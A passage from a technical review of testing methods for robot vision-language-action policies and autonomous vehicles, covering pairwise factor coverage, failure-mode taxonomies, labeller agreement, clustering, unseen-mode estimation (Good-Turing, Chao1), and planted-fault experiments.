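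There is no strong reason to expect the same numbers for a neural network. A bug in a program is often a wrong branch that depends on a few variables, while a policy computes every action from the whole image and instruction.

The relevant question is whether factors interact, meaning that changing two together has an effect that the separate changes do not predict. In VLATest, 61% of successful tests still succeeded after a change of light, and 34% after a change of camera. If the two effects were independent, about 21% should still succeed after both changes. VLATest changed only one factor at a time, so its data cannot show whether the true figure is higher or lower.

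Studies that changed two factors together disagree. Xie and colleagues (2023), who built the simulated benchmark Factor World, found that the effects of most pairs of factors did not compound. For example, new table textures together with new distractors were no harder for their policies than new textures alone. If that held generally, single-factor tests would find most problems. But in LIBERO-Plus (2025), which perturbs the LIBERO tasks, VLAs tended to do worse under two perturbations at once than the separate results would predict. The policies and tasks differ, so both results may be right.

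There is clearer evidence that instructions need at least t = 2. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, split instructions into five factors (verb, colour, object, size and place), which combine into 6,480 different instructions. For each pair of factors they trained six policies on data in which the two always went together, so that every blue object was a star and every red one a cup, for example. They then asked for a blue cup in a scene with only a blue star and a red cup. No object fits, so the robot's choice shows which word it followed. They summarise the choices as

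(N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of rollouts that followed the first and the second factor.

For colour against object, π0.5 scored 57%, so it followed the colour in 79% of the rollouts that followed either word. All six policies favoured colour over object, though OpenVLA-OFT scored only 17.5%. OpenVLA-OFT followed the verb more often than the object, while the other five did the opposite. A language model judged the videos and agreed with human annotators on 89% of a sample of 80.

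With six colours and six objects, a suite of the six trained pairs has 100% single-factor coverage but covers only 6 of the 36 possible pairs. A pairwise suite also includes the other 30, which are the only combinations where the policy has to choose between the colour word and the object word. Qi and colleagues correlated colour with object on purpose, so their experiment does not show how common such failures are in policies trained on ordinary data.

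Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, studied the related question of which combinations a policy has to see in training. Their robot puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons, so there are 64 tasks. They chose 16 tasks that together contain every pair of instruction values exactly once. A policy trained on these succeeded in 78.2% of rollouts on the other 48 tasks. A policy trained on the same total number of demonstrations, spread over all 64 tasks, succeeded in 78.6%. New triples therefore seem to have caused almost no failures once the policy had seen all the pairs.

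Policies trained on fewer tasks generally succeeded more often on an unseen task when more of its three pairs had appeared in training. Policies trained on only four tasks, which together contained every object, container and button, almost never succeeded on the rest. Because these policies' failures were associated with pairs missing from training, a pairwise test suite would probably have found them.

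Coverage at t = 2 may not be enough for every policy. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained their policies from scratch on short tasks rather than starting from a pretrained VLA, and they expect that longer tasks may need higher-order coverage. Their 16 tasks also varied only the instruction. The policy trained on all 64 tasks still failed about one rollout in five, and unfamiliar instructions can't explain those failures.

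Interactions between the task and the scene also matter. In VLATest, changing the lighting cut the number of successes at picking up an object by more than half (from 895 to 404), but cut successes at moving one object near another by only 5%. A suite that varied the lighting only in the second task would have full single-factor coverage of both lighting and task, but would make the policies look robust to lighting changes.

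Only one of these studies, by Darwish and colleagues, selected VLA tests by pairwise coverage, and it found many failures. After removing three instructions that were already in the benchmark, they had 87 tests, of which a language model classed 24 as feasible. OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and π0.5 all succeeded on the ten original benchmark instructions and on 48% to 92% of paraphrases of them, but none completed any of the 24 feasible new instructions. In 43 of the 87 rollouts, OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training instead of the one it was given.

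This weakness is important, but it is poor evidence for pairwise selection, because every feasible test failed and any one of them would have exposed it. Darwish and colleagues also kept all objects in fixed positions, so they could not test whether wording and layout interact.

On this evidence, pairwise coverage is a reasonable minimum for robot policies, and single-factor coverage is too weak. It is unclear whether covering triples is worth the extra tests, because nobody in these studies counted how many failures needed three factors. Counting them would require testers to change the factors of a failing scene back one at a time, rerunning the policy after each change until it succeeds.

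### Factors nobody listed

Alexander and colleagues describe a courier robot whose developers planned for ice but not for snow. When the robot swerves off the road to avoid a crash, its software treats the ground as grass, and the robot slides towards a group of children with a sledge. Tests in dry, wet and icy weather would have covered every condition the software distinguished, but not snow.

Suppose the toy case has a fifth factor with two levels, such as a matt or glossy table, and every test uses a matt table. While the tester's list omits this factor, a suite that runs all sixteen cells has 100% coverage at every t. Once the tester adds it, the same suite covers 32 of 40 pairs and 16 of 32 cells. A policy that always fails on glossy tables could pass every test in this suite.

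Wang and colleagues name several factors that VLATest leaves out, including the number of light sources and the camera's resolution and internal optical parameters. On a physical robot, such factors change whether or not anyone lists them, as the failed attempt to repeat the shirt-folding after the laboratory was reorganised suggests. In a simulator, they keep their default values in every scene, so generating more scenes doesn't vary them.

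## Counting distinct failure modes and estimating the unseen ones

A simulator can record that two rollouts failed, but not whether they failed in the same way. The tester has to sort the failures into modes before counting them, and reasonable ways of sorting give different counts. Any count also leaves out the modes that no test has reached, and the tester can only estimate how many of those there are.

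### Circumstance, behaviour and cause

Failures can be grouped into modes by a shared circumstance such as dim light, a shared behaviour such as a missed grasp, or a shared cause. Which of these the modes describe often depends on the data being clustered. Clustering scene parameters or first camera images groups failures by circumstance, because these data describe the scene before the robot moves. Clustering recorded gripper paths groups failures by behaviour, because the paths show what the robot did. Establishing a cause takes an experiment, such as restoring the factors of a failing scene to their original values one at a time.

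Annotators often infer the cause of a failure from recordings. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the annotators replayed the logs and videos of each failed trial and labelled the trial by the earliest error that led to the failure. A poor grasp followed by a drifting arm counts as a grasp error. This rule gives every failure one label, but the annotators don't test whether a better grasp would have prevented the drift.

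### Hand-written taxonomies

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 90 simulated tasks whose instructions were new to both policies. One annotator assigned each failing instruction to one of four failure modes.

| Mode | What goes wrong | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Misreads a relative reference such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
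| Perception failure | Takes the wrong object although the instruction names it directly | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right target but misjudges how far or how hard to move | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

When the robot takes the wrong object, the wording of the instruction determines whether the failure belongs to the first or second mode. A tester who looked only at behaviour would probably merge these two, leaving three modes. The largest would then contain 72% of the failing instructions for each of the two policies.

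Kwon and colleagues also tested part of their taxonomy. They expected a small added movement, such as pushing the gripper further down for half a second, to fix only execution misalignment. On a physical arm whose base they had moved, the added movement raised success at picking and placing a familiar object from 10 of 30 trials to 30 of 30. It did not help with failures at folding a shirt or stacking boxes, which they had classed as planning failures. In simulation, retries with the added movement succeeded after 33 of the 64 execution failures. Some of those retries may have succeeded by chance, because the experiment did not compare them with retries without the movement.

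Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, worked with a cheap desktop arm. They trained three VLAs and ACT, an imitation-learning policy without language pretraining, on four tasks: moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks into a box and inserting a pen into a holder. Each policy attempted each task 20 times, and 181 of the 320 attempts failed. Their taxonomy has four modes:

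- Grasp instability: the robot gets no stable grip, or the object slips.
- Repetition loop: the robot repeats movements without making progress.
- State mismatch: the robot carries on as if an earlier step had worked, for example by transporting an object it never picked up.
- Precision misalignment: the robot does the right thing but not accurately enough.

The paper's rule gives each failure a single primary mode, but its published counts add up to between 2.4 and 3 labels per failure.

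| Policy | Failures | Grasp instability | Repetition loop | State mismatch | Precision misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 53 | 50 | 49 | 52 | 8 |
| SmolVLA | 54 | 50 | 51 | 38 | 4 |
| Wall-X | 39 | 39 | 39 | 24 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 35 | 32 | 32 | 16 | 5 |

In snack packing, all 59 failed attempts have the first three labels. These may be stages of one event, in which the robot fails to grip a snack, moves its empty gripper to the box and starts again. If so, an annotator who labelled only the earliest error would count one mode instead of three. A tester who counted each behaviour separately for each task would get 14 modes from the whole benchmark.

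The number of failure modes barely distinguishes the four policies. Three show all four modes and Wall-X shows three, although the policies' failure counts range from 35 to 54. With so few categories, the number of modes saturates as quickly as coverage of a coarse grid. The list of modes may also be incomplete, since π0.5's only failed pen transfer has no label.

### How far labellers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between two labellers with Cohen's kappa:

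κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the labellers agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

For *HELM* (2026), which adds a memory to VLAs, two annotators labelled 83 failed OpenVLA episodes using three failure modes and reached an average kappa of 0.81. They could consult the simulator's log of completed steps and its checks on collisions and reach, which probably made agreement easier than with video alone. The reported shares of the modes are less trustworthy because they add up to exactly 100%. Since 18% of the episodes had more than one label, the total should be at least 118%.

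Agreement was lower in *RoboGaze* (2026), for which annotators labelled each of 914 videos twice. The videos came from world models, which are networks that generate video of a robot acting. Kappa was 0.74 for whether a failure had occurred and 0.66 for its type, and it fell to 0.63 and 0.56 for videos longer than 80 seconds. These numbers may not carry over to policy tests, because generated video can contain errors that a physical rollout can't, such as a vanishing object.

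Both results measure how consistently people apply a given list of categories. Two testers who each wrote their own list could still count different numbers of failure modes.

### Clustering and its threshold

A clustering program needs a distance and usually a threshold, but no list. The simplest version joins any two failures whose distance is at most the threshold and counts each connected group as one mode. With the Hamming distance, the three suites in the constructed example give these counts.

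| Suite | Failing scenes | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | True modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0111, 1101 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1000, 1001, 0101, 1101 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1111 three times | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No threshold gives the right count for B, and at threshold 1 suite A seems to have reached more modes than B. Scenes 1001 and 1101 differ only in the light, but the policy fails in them for different reasons. The two failing scenes of A share a cause but differ in object position and camera. More tests would not correct the counts, because at threshold 1 all six failing cells of the example join into a single cluster.

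The widely used k-means algorithm needs no threshold, but the tester has to choose the number of clusters, k, beforehand. An algorithm can choose k using a criterion of fit, but different criteria can give different values. Clustering images also depends on how well the encoder represents them, so two failures with the same cause may end up in different clusters because the tablecloth changed. Researchers who cluster the errors of image classifiers into presumed faults have to make the same choices.

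### Taxonomies written by a language model

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) group written explanations of failures instead of raw images. Their program first picks dissimilar frames from around each failure. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then describes what happened and infers a cause. A language model, o4-mini, sorts all the explanations into named failure modes several times, using differently worded prompts, and merges the resulting lists. Finally, it assigns each failure to the modes that fit and flags any failure that fits none.

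They tested the method on RoboFail, a collection of failed kitchen tasks for which experts had defined eight modes. A language model judged that Gemini's explanation matched the experts' in 76% of the 100 simulated videos and 57% of the 30 real ones. To compare the lists of modes, Gupta and colleagues used a score that they call taxonomy coverage:

TC = (1/N) · Σⱼ maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ

N is the number of expert modes, and Sᵢⱼ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between discovered mode i and expert mode j. Single lists scored 0.90 on average, and the merged list scored 1.00. BERTopic, a program that clusters text embeddings, sorted the same explanations into only four broad groups and scored 0.63.

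The method also assigned individual failures to modes well. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85.5%, compared with 32.4% for choosing the mode with the most similar embedding.

A taxonomy coverage of 1 doesn't mean that the number of modes is right. If o4-mini had split every mode into two with nearly the same description, each expert mode would still have a match and the score would still be 1. The evaluation is also not fully independent, because o4-mini both wrote the taxonomy and scored its similarity to the experts' list.

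There is better evidence that the modes are useful. Gupta and colleagues applied the method to a robot that navigates offices by camera, and collected 40,000 extra training samples in places that matched the discovered modes. The failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when the same number of samples was spread evenly. The policy was therefore weak in the places that matched the modes, though a longer or shorter list of modes might have worked as well. Gupta and colleagues say that no single taxonomy is the correct one.

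### Cluster coverage and entropy

To compare generators, a tester can pool their failures and divide them into k clusters. A generator's cluster coverage is the share of these clusters that contain at least one of its failures. (FATE-VLA's share of objects with at least one failure is similar, with one cluster per object.) Cluster entropy measures how evenly the failures are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

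where pᵢ is the share of the generator's failures in cluster i. Dividing H by its maximum, ln k, gives a score between 0 and 1.

In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) reported both measures for models that interpret images of a car's interior. The models either answered fixed questions, such as whether the driver wears a seat belt, or wrote a caption. Sorokin and colleagues compared a search algorithm that rewarded both failure and diversity with random scenes. They clustered the failing scenes with k-means on CLIP embeddings but did not report k.

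| Task and model | Coverage: search | Coverage: random | Entropy: search | Entropy: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-5-Chat | 100% | 100% | 97.5 | 91.5 |
| Captions, GPT-5-Chat | 82.6% | 37.8% | 92.5 | 80.4 |
| Captions, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.4% | 23.7% | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Captions, MoonDream2 | 79.3% | 73.6% | 91.7 | 92.1 |

The number of failures may explain much of this pattern. In question answering, a single wrong answer made a scene count as failed, so GPT-5-Chat failed in roughly 535 scenes per run of the search and 400 per random run, enough to fill every cluster in both cases. Captioning runs had far fewer failures, and Gemini failed much less often on random scenes than on those from the search. MoonDream2 failed about equally often on both, and its coverage was also similar. Comparing equal numbers of failures from each generator would show whether the search found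 more varied failures or just more of them.

The definition of a failure affects the results even before clustering. Under the strict rule, GPT-5-Chat failed in 88% of the search's scenes and 72% of the random ones. When Sorokin and colleagues counted a scene as a failure only if the weighted share of correct answers was at most 0.8, the rates fell to 10.5% and 1.8%. For the same scenes and answers, the search's failure rate went from 1.2 times the random rate to almost 6 times.

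These clusters also group failures by how the scene looks. GPT-5-Chat most often misread the driver's emotion, and next most often the direction of the baby seat. Both errors can occur in similar-looking cars, so they can end up in the same cluster.

### Estimating the modes not yet found

Ecologists use statistics to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these statistics to software testing by treating each test as a sampled animal and each distinct program behaviour as a species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) stresses that the approach doesn't depend on the programming language or on what the tester is looking for, so the failure modes of a robot policy can also be treated as species.

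Suppose 60 failures fall into nine modes of sizes 30, 15, 7, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The entropy is 1.44, and its exponential gives an effective number of 4.2 modes, which is below nine because three modes account for most of the failures. The effective number weights modes by frequency, so a tester would need separate weights to account for severity.

The estimates of what is missing depend on the rare modes. Let f₁ be the number of modes seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice, here 4 and 2. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is

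f₁ / n = 4/60 = 6.7%

Any of the 60 failures could have come last, and four of them would have revealed a new mode if they had. If the 60 failures came from 200 rollouts, the chance that the next rollout reveals a new mode is 4/200, or 2%.

The Chao1 formula estimates the total number of modes from the number already found, S:

S + f₁² / (2f₂) = 9 + 16/4 = 13

If f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of failure modes seen exactly once and twice, then f₁²/(2f₂) estimates a lower bound on f₀, the number of unseen modes. A mode that makes up a share p of all failures appears zero, one or two times among n failures with probabilities of about e^(−np), np·e^(−np) and ½(np)²·e^(−np). Adding these up over all modes gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂. For these expected values, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that f₁² is at most 2f₀f₂, and dividing by 2f₂ gives the bound. According to Böhme, adding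 f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of observed modes gives an unbiased estimate of the total if the very rare modes are about equally common.

A tester deciding whether to continue can also forecast how many modes m further failures would bring:

S + f₀ · [1 − (1 − f₁/(n·f₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

If four modes remain unseen (f₀ = 4), another 60 failures should raise the number of observed modes from 9 to about 11.5. Böhme repeats a rule of thumb from ecology that such forecasts should not go beyond twice the size of the original sample.

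All of this assumes correct labels. Böhme mentions that bumblebee experts were right only 60% of the time when asked whether two pictures showed the same species. In the example, one labelling decision changes the estimates considerably.

| Grouping | Modes found | Effective number | Chance that the next failure is new | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 4.2 | 6.7% | 13 |
| Two single failures merged | 8 | 4.1 | 3.3% | 8.7 |
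| One pair split in two | 10 | 4.3 | 10% | 28 |

The effective number of modes hardly changes because it depends mostly on the common modes, whereas Chao1 depends on the rare ones, for which labellers have the fewest examples to compare.

Estimates of the number of unseen failure modes are meaningless when annotators must choose from a fixed taxonomy. Böhme gives a version of the formulas for tests with several labels, which would suit the SO-101 data. Every mode in that data appears in at least 17 failures, so the estimated number of missing modes is zero. But the annotators had only four labels to choose from, so they couldn't report any other mode they saw.

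Rare modes are also easy to miss altogether. If a mode has a 1% chance of appearing in each test, 100 independent tests miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If a policy has twenty such modes, 100 tests will miss about seven.

### Adaptive generators

Both estimates assume independent tests and a constant probability for each mode. A random sampler meets these assumptions, but MAP-Elites and FATE-VLA don't, because they use earlier results to choose the next scenes. Suppose a generator slightly changes each of the four scenes that produced the modes seen only once, and the policy fails in the same way each time. No mode now has exactly one failure, so the estimated chance of a new mode drops from 6.7% to zero and Chao1 drops from 13 to 9, even though the generator has explored nothing new. A generator that avoids scenes like the earlier ones can raise both estimates, because it leaves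 many modes with only one failure.

Böhme observed such a bias with AFL, a program that tests software by mutating inputs that reached new code. When AFL tested an image library, the number of distinct execution paths seemed to level off at about 3,000 after almost six hours, then rose steeply. After a week and 973 million inputs, AFL had found 5,392 paths, close to the estimated total of 5,408. By then the bias had faded as new paths became rare. A robot test generator that runs 200 rollouts, as FATE-VLA does, probably stops before the bias fades.

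Böhme excludes tools that make every test exercise a new path, because their tests never repeat a species. For other adaptive tools, he suggests corrections as future work. One is to forecast how many discoveries the next batch will make, compare the forecast with the result and adjust later estimates by the error. Another is to analyse the program's code for signs of a coming jump, which would be hard to do for a policy whose behaviour comes from learned weights.

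A tester can also reserve some rollouts, say 60 of 200, for a random sampler that does not change during testing, though this leaves fewer for the adaptive search. Here n is the number of random rollouts, and f₁ is the number of modes that appear exactly once in them and that the adaptive search has not found. The ratio f₁/n estimates the chance that the next random rollout reveals a new mode.

### Modes outside the generator's reach

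Böhme's estimates hold only for inputs that the generator can produce. If the generator never changes the table's surface, a failure that needs a glossy table has probability zero and adds nothing to f₁ or f₂. π0.5 had scored 95% on pick-and-place before Kwon and colleagues moved the robot's base. No number of tests with the base in its old position would have revealed the failures that appeared after the move, so the estimated number of missing modes would not have included them.

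Some failure modes can occur only after the robot has completed an earlier step. Böhme compares a similar problem in software to species that live only on Madagascar, which a survey misses if it doesn't cover the island. If a policy can't grip the pen, tests can't reveal whether it can insert the pen into the holder. Improving the grip can therefore increase the number of modes found, even if the policy has become better at the task.

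## Experiments where the faults are known beforehand

A tester who has found some of a policy's failure modes can only estimate how many remain. If the tester planted the faults, or has already run the policy in every cell of the situation space, the failures are known before the suite runs. The tester can then check which of them the suite missed and whether suites with higher scores miss fewer. Inozemtseva and Holmes used this design when they counted the mutants that each Java suite caught.

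Researchers have run experiments with known faults on simulated cars, a simulated drone and one physical robot arm. Only the arm ran a vision-language-action (VLA) model, so most of this evidence comes from simpler controllers.

### Planted faults in a simulated car

In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) ran the experiment that Alexander and colleagues had proposed four years earlier. Their simulated car drives through a randomly generated road network, past parked and moving cars, until it finds a target location. The simulator logs an accident if the car hits something, leaves the road or crosses the centre line without good reason. The situation space has three factors: the target's distance from the start, from the last junction and from the nearest obstacle. Each factor has six levels, which gives 216 cells.

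Hawkins and Alexander wrote 20 faults into the car's software and used seven that were relatively easy to trigger. One slightly misplaces the points the car steers towards, and another halves the range at which it looks for road markings.

The coverage-guided generator drew 20,000 random maps and ran each one only if the cell it belonged to was still empty. The random generator ran every map it drew and had the same computing time. Both ran each map they used seven times, once with each fault, and Hawkins and Alexander repeated the whole comparison five times. These are the averages for one repetition.

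| | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells filled | about 80% | 36% |
| Planted faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

The 218 random maps filled only 36% of the cells. They would have filled about 64% if all cells had been equally likely, so the random generator strongly favoured some cells. The coverage filter corrected this and more than doubled the coverage, but it revealed no additional faults.

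Each guided map revealed slightly more faults on average than a random one, but took longer to run because the car had further to drive. Multiplying the number of maps by the faults revealed per map gives about 860 fault-revealing runs for the guided generator and 980 for the random one. Most of the guided maps' advantage per map comes from two faults that affect the car only while it is overtaking. Guided maps revealed each of these two faults 16 percentage points more often than random maps did, and each of the other five only 3 to 6 points more often. Hawkins and Alexander suggest that a car on a long route has more chances to overtake.

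A further experiment varied the number of candidate maps from 200 to 2,500, and the resulting suites filled between 38% and 68% of the cells. Coverage explained only 17% of the variation in the share of runs that revealed a fault. This share is an average per run, so it can't show whether suites with higher coverage reveal more distinct faults.

### Easy faults and unreliable software

Hawkins and Alexander blame the result partly on the faults, which were so easy to find that random maps already did very well. A simple calculation supports this explanation. If a fault causes accidents in only one of the 216 cells, and every cell is equally likely to be that one, a suite that fills 170 cells catches it 79% of the time, compared with 36% for a suite that fills 78. If the fault instead affects half of the cells, both suites are almost certain to catch it. The seven faults were broad like this,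 so the experiment could not have detected the advantage that coverage should have with narrow faults.

They also blame the car's immature software. About a third of the runs contained an accident even when no fault was planted. The program counted a fault as found if the faulty code had run and an accident had occurred, whatever caused the accident. With seven harmless faults whose code ran in every map, the program would therefore have reported finding about 2.3 faults per map, and all seven over 170 maps. Some of the guided maps' advantage may also come from this error, since a longer drive leaves more time for unrelated accidents.

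Their third concern is that the factors were indirect. All three are distances, chosen because they were easy to implement, and very different maps can have the same three distances. Two maps in one cell might therefore test the car in different ways, which would violate the uniformity assumption.

### The junction experiments

Tahir and Alexander (2021) used more direct factors in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their car meets another car at a T-junction in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. One factor is the pair of routes the two cars take, with twelve levels. The other eight are weather and road conditions, such as fog density and friction, with six levels each. The coverage-based generator counts how often it has used each level and favours the least used.

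These factors define about 20 million cells, so neither generator could cover more than a tiny share of them in 100 runs. But a uniform random sampler would include all twelve pairs of routes in 100 runs with a probability of 99.8%. Both suites therefore had practically full single-factor coverage. They differed mainly in how evenly they repeated each level, so the experiment provides little evidence about the coverage of combinations.

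The car brakes when a neural network is confident enough that it sees another car, and that car is within a set distance and near enough to the centre of the image. Each planted fault changes one of these thresholds. Tahir and Alexander ran the same 100 situations with and without each fault, so they could subtract the accidents that happened without it. The last column of the table gives the milder faults of a later experiment.

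| Planted fault | Normal value | 2021 value | Failures, coverage-based | Failures, random | 2023 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 30 | 30 | |
| Confidence needed to detect a car | 0.70 | 0.95 | 58 | 69 | 0.80 |
| Part of the image that counts as ahead | 0.02–0.98 | 0.3–0.6 | 51 | 54 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Distance threshold for braking | 2.5 m | 1 m | 37 | 40 | 1.5 m |

Both suites exposed all three faults. The random suite had more failures each time, but even the largest difference, 69 against 58, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the generators were equally good.

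Tahir and Alexander argue that sampling situations evenly also makes the failure rate of each situation more trustworthy. In their random suite, some pairs of routes had a failure rate of 100%, which they attribute to uneven sampling. The benefit is small at their budget. With 100 runs spread evenly over twelve pairs of routes, each pair gets about eight runs. If a pair's true failure rate is 30%, the estimate then has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

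Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, repeated the experiment with the milder faults. They expected the coverage-based generator to do better once the faults were harder to find, but random generation again revealed more failures overall. With the milder braking fault, the coverage-based suite produced 27 failures, fewer than with no fault at all. Proma and Alexander suggest that the car's simple algorithm and single camera may be responsible. Because a planted fault shouldn't make the car safer, the lower count also suggests that the experiment can't measure effects of this size.

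The follow-up experiments count somewhat against the explanation that the factors were indirect, since more direct factors didn't help. They barely test the explanation about easy faults. Proma and Alexander made the faults milder, but each fault still changed a single threshold that applies in every situation, whereas Hawkins and Alexander had suggested faults that depend on several properties of a situation at once, like M2 in the sixteen-cell example. The explanation about immature software remains untested, because the new car crashed in 30% of the runs without any planted fault.

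### Choosing the faults more systematically

In all three car experiments, the researchers chose the faults informally, so the results may depend on which faults came to mind. In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) derived their faults from HAZOP, a hazard analysis method in which engineers apply guidewords such as "late" or "more" to each function of a system and ask what would go wrong.

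One experiment introduced three faults, called "late", "unintended" and "more", into a simulated drone that surveys a mine. With "late", the drone detected people three seconds too late. With "unintended", it received a false collision warning every 20 seconds. With "more", it used a higher threshold for treating a waypoint as reached. The first fault kept the drone from slowing down near a person, and the other two made it crash.

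The situation space has five factors with two levels each, such as light or darkness and whether a person is present, which gives 32 cells. SCALOFT generates situations at random and then marks the cells they fill, so coverage doesn't guide the tests. Proma and colleagues report no comparison with another generator. Finding all three faults therefore shows that the monitoring works, but not that higher coverage helped. The way they chose the faults is a useful change, because it would make a future comparison of generators depend less on the researchers' imagination.

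### Measuring distance to every known failure

A tester can run a system over the whole situation space and record where it fails, instead of planting faults. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, did this for an automated parking system and a handwritten-digit classifier. In the parking test, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. The factors are the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts to walk. The system fails if the car comes too close to the pedestrian while moving too fast.

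They divided each factor into 25 values and ran all 15,625 combinations in the simulator, which took about 43 hours. The 558 failing combinations form the reference set Z. A generator that finds a set of failures A then gets a score called Coverage Inverted Distance (CID):

CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) · Σ min d(z, a)

The sum runs over all reference failures z, and the minimum over the failures a that the generator found. The score is the average distance from a known failure to the nearest one found, so lower is better. In the sixteen-cell example, the reference set is the six failing cells. With the Hamming distance, suite B scores 0.33, A scores 0.83 and C scores 1.5, so B ranks first under CID, although it ranked last under mean pairwise distance.

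CID measures how much of the failing region a suite covers, which can differ from how many failure modes it reaches. A suite that failed in all four cells of M1 would score 0.5. One that failed only in 0111 and 1000 would reach both modes but score 0.83.

Adding a failure to A never raises the distance to the nearest failure and often lowers it, so generators need equal test budgets for a fair comparison. Sorokin and colleagues claim that the number of failures in A does not affect CID, but this is true only in the sense that the average is over the reference set. In this experiment, each generator had 2,000 runs for parking and 1,000 for digits.

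### Why two searches covered failures less well than random tests

Sorokin and colleagues compared random sampling with two search algorithms, NSGA-II, which imitates evolution, and OMOPSO, which imitates a swarm. Both algorithms optimize several objectives at once. In the parking test, the objectives were a small distance to the pedestrian and a high speed at that distance. The algorithms search for Pareto-optimal tests, meaning tests for which no other test is better on one objective and at least as good on the rest.

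The paper gives a geometric reason why this should cover failures poorly. With two objectives, the Pareto-optimal results form at most a curve, while the failing results fill an area. With m objectives, the front has at most m − 1 dimensions and the failing region has m. A search that converges on the front therefore misses most of the failing region. But this argument applies only to where the search ends up. Sorokin and colleagues also counted all the failures found on the way there, so the argument alone isn't enough to predict how the algorithms should score.

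The table gives the average CID for parking over ten repetitions, under three definitions of failure. NSGA-II-D is NSGA-II with added diversity.

| Definition of failure | Failing share of the grid | Random | NSGA-II | OMOPSO | NSGA-II-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.106 | 0.153 |
| Medium | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.326 | 0.243 |
| Strict | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.451 | 0.313 |

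Random sampling has the best average in every row. Its advantage over NSGA-II is statistically significant under the first two definitions but not the strict one. On the digits, it was significantly better than all three algorithms under every definition. For parking, random sampling also ranked first with coarser reference sets and with reference points placed differently.

Counting failures would have given the opposite result. In one parking run under the loose definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random sampling found 89, but most of NSGA-II's failures were close together. OMOPSO found only 57 but covered the failing region better than NSGA-II.

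NSGA-II-D adds an objective to NSGA-II, the distance of a test from an archive of earlier tests, and replaces some of the worst tests in each generation with random ones. On average, these changes closed 52.1% of the gap between NSGA-II and random sampling. Because Sorokin and colleagues introduced them together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from rewarding diversity and how much from the random tests, which make the search more like random sampling.

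The ranking also depends on the budget. Random sampling overtook NSGA-II-D only after about 500 runs under the medium definition and 1,500 under the strict one. Many robot tests stop well before that, as FATE-VLA does after 200 rollouts. If 0.4% of the situation space fails, 200 random rollouts find no failure 45% of the time. A search that rewards diversity could therefore be the better choice for rare failures and small budgets, even though it lost in the final comparison. Sorokin and colleagues excluded the MAP-Elites family of algorithms because it isn't based on Pareto optimisation, so the result doesn't extend to it.

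### A complete map for a physical robot

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, published in July 2026, contains the closest equivalent for a VLA. Liao and colleagues further trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot and putting a block inside. They then ran each task with the object at every reachable point of an 11 × 11 grid on the table, at three table heights and with three external camera positions. This took 2,331 trials (804 for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third), or roughly 39 hours of robot time at about a minute per trial.

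Liao and colleagues used the map to test a way of choosing trials. After 30 random trials, a statistical model predicts the policy's score for every untried combination and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The program then picks the combination whose result should be most informative and updates the model with that result. Since all the results already existed, they could replay this process many times without moving the robot.

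With a budget of 100 trials, the active method typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing to reach random testing's lowest prediction error. On a second measure, which also rewards realistic estimates of uncertainty, it typically needed 50 to 65 fewer. Both measure how well the model predicts the policy's score at each combination across the whole map. A method could do well on them and still miss a small failing region, because a few wrong predictions have little effect on the overall result.

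Researchers could use the same map to evaluate coverage and diversity measures. They could draw several thousand suites of equal size from the 804 trials of one task, score each suite, and look up which failures it would have found. They could then check whether higher scores go with a lower CID or with more distinct failing regions, and whether the same measure does best on the other two tasks. Liao and colleagues did not score any suite for coverage or diversity.

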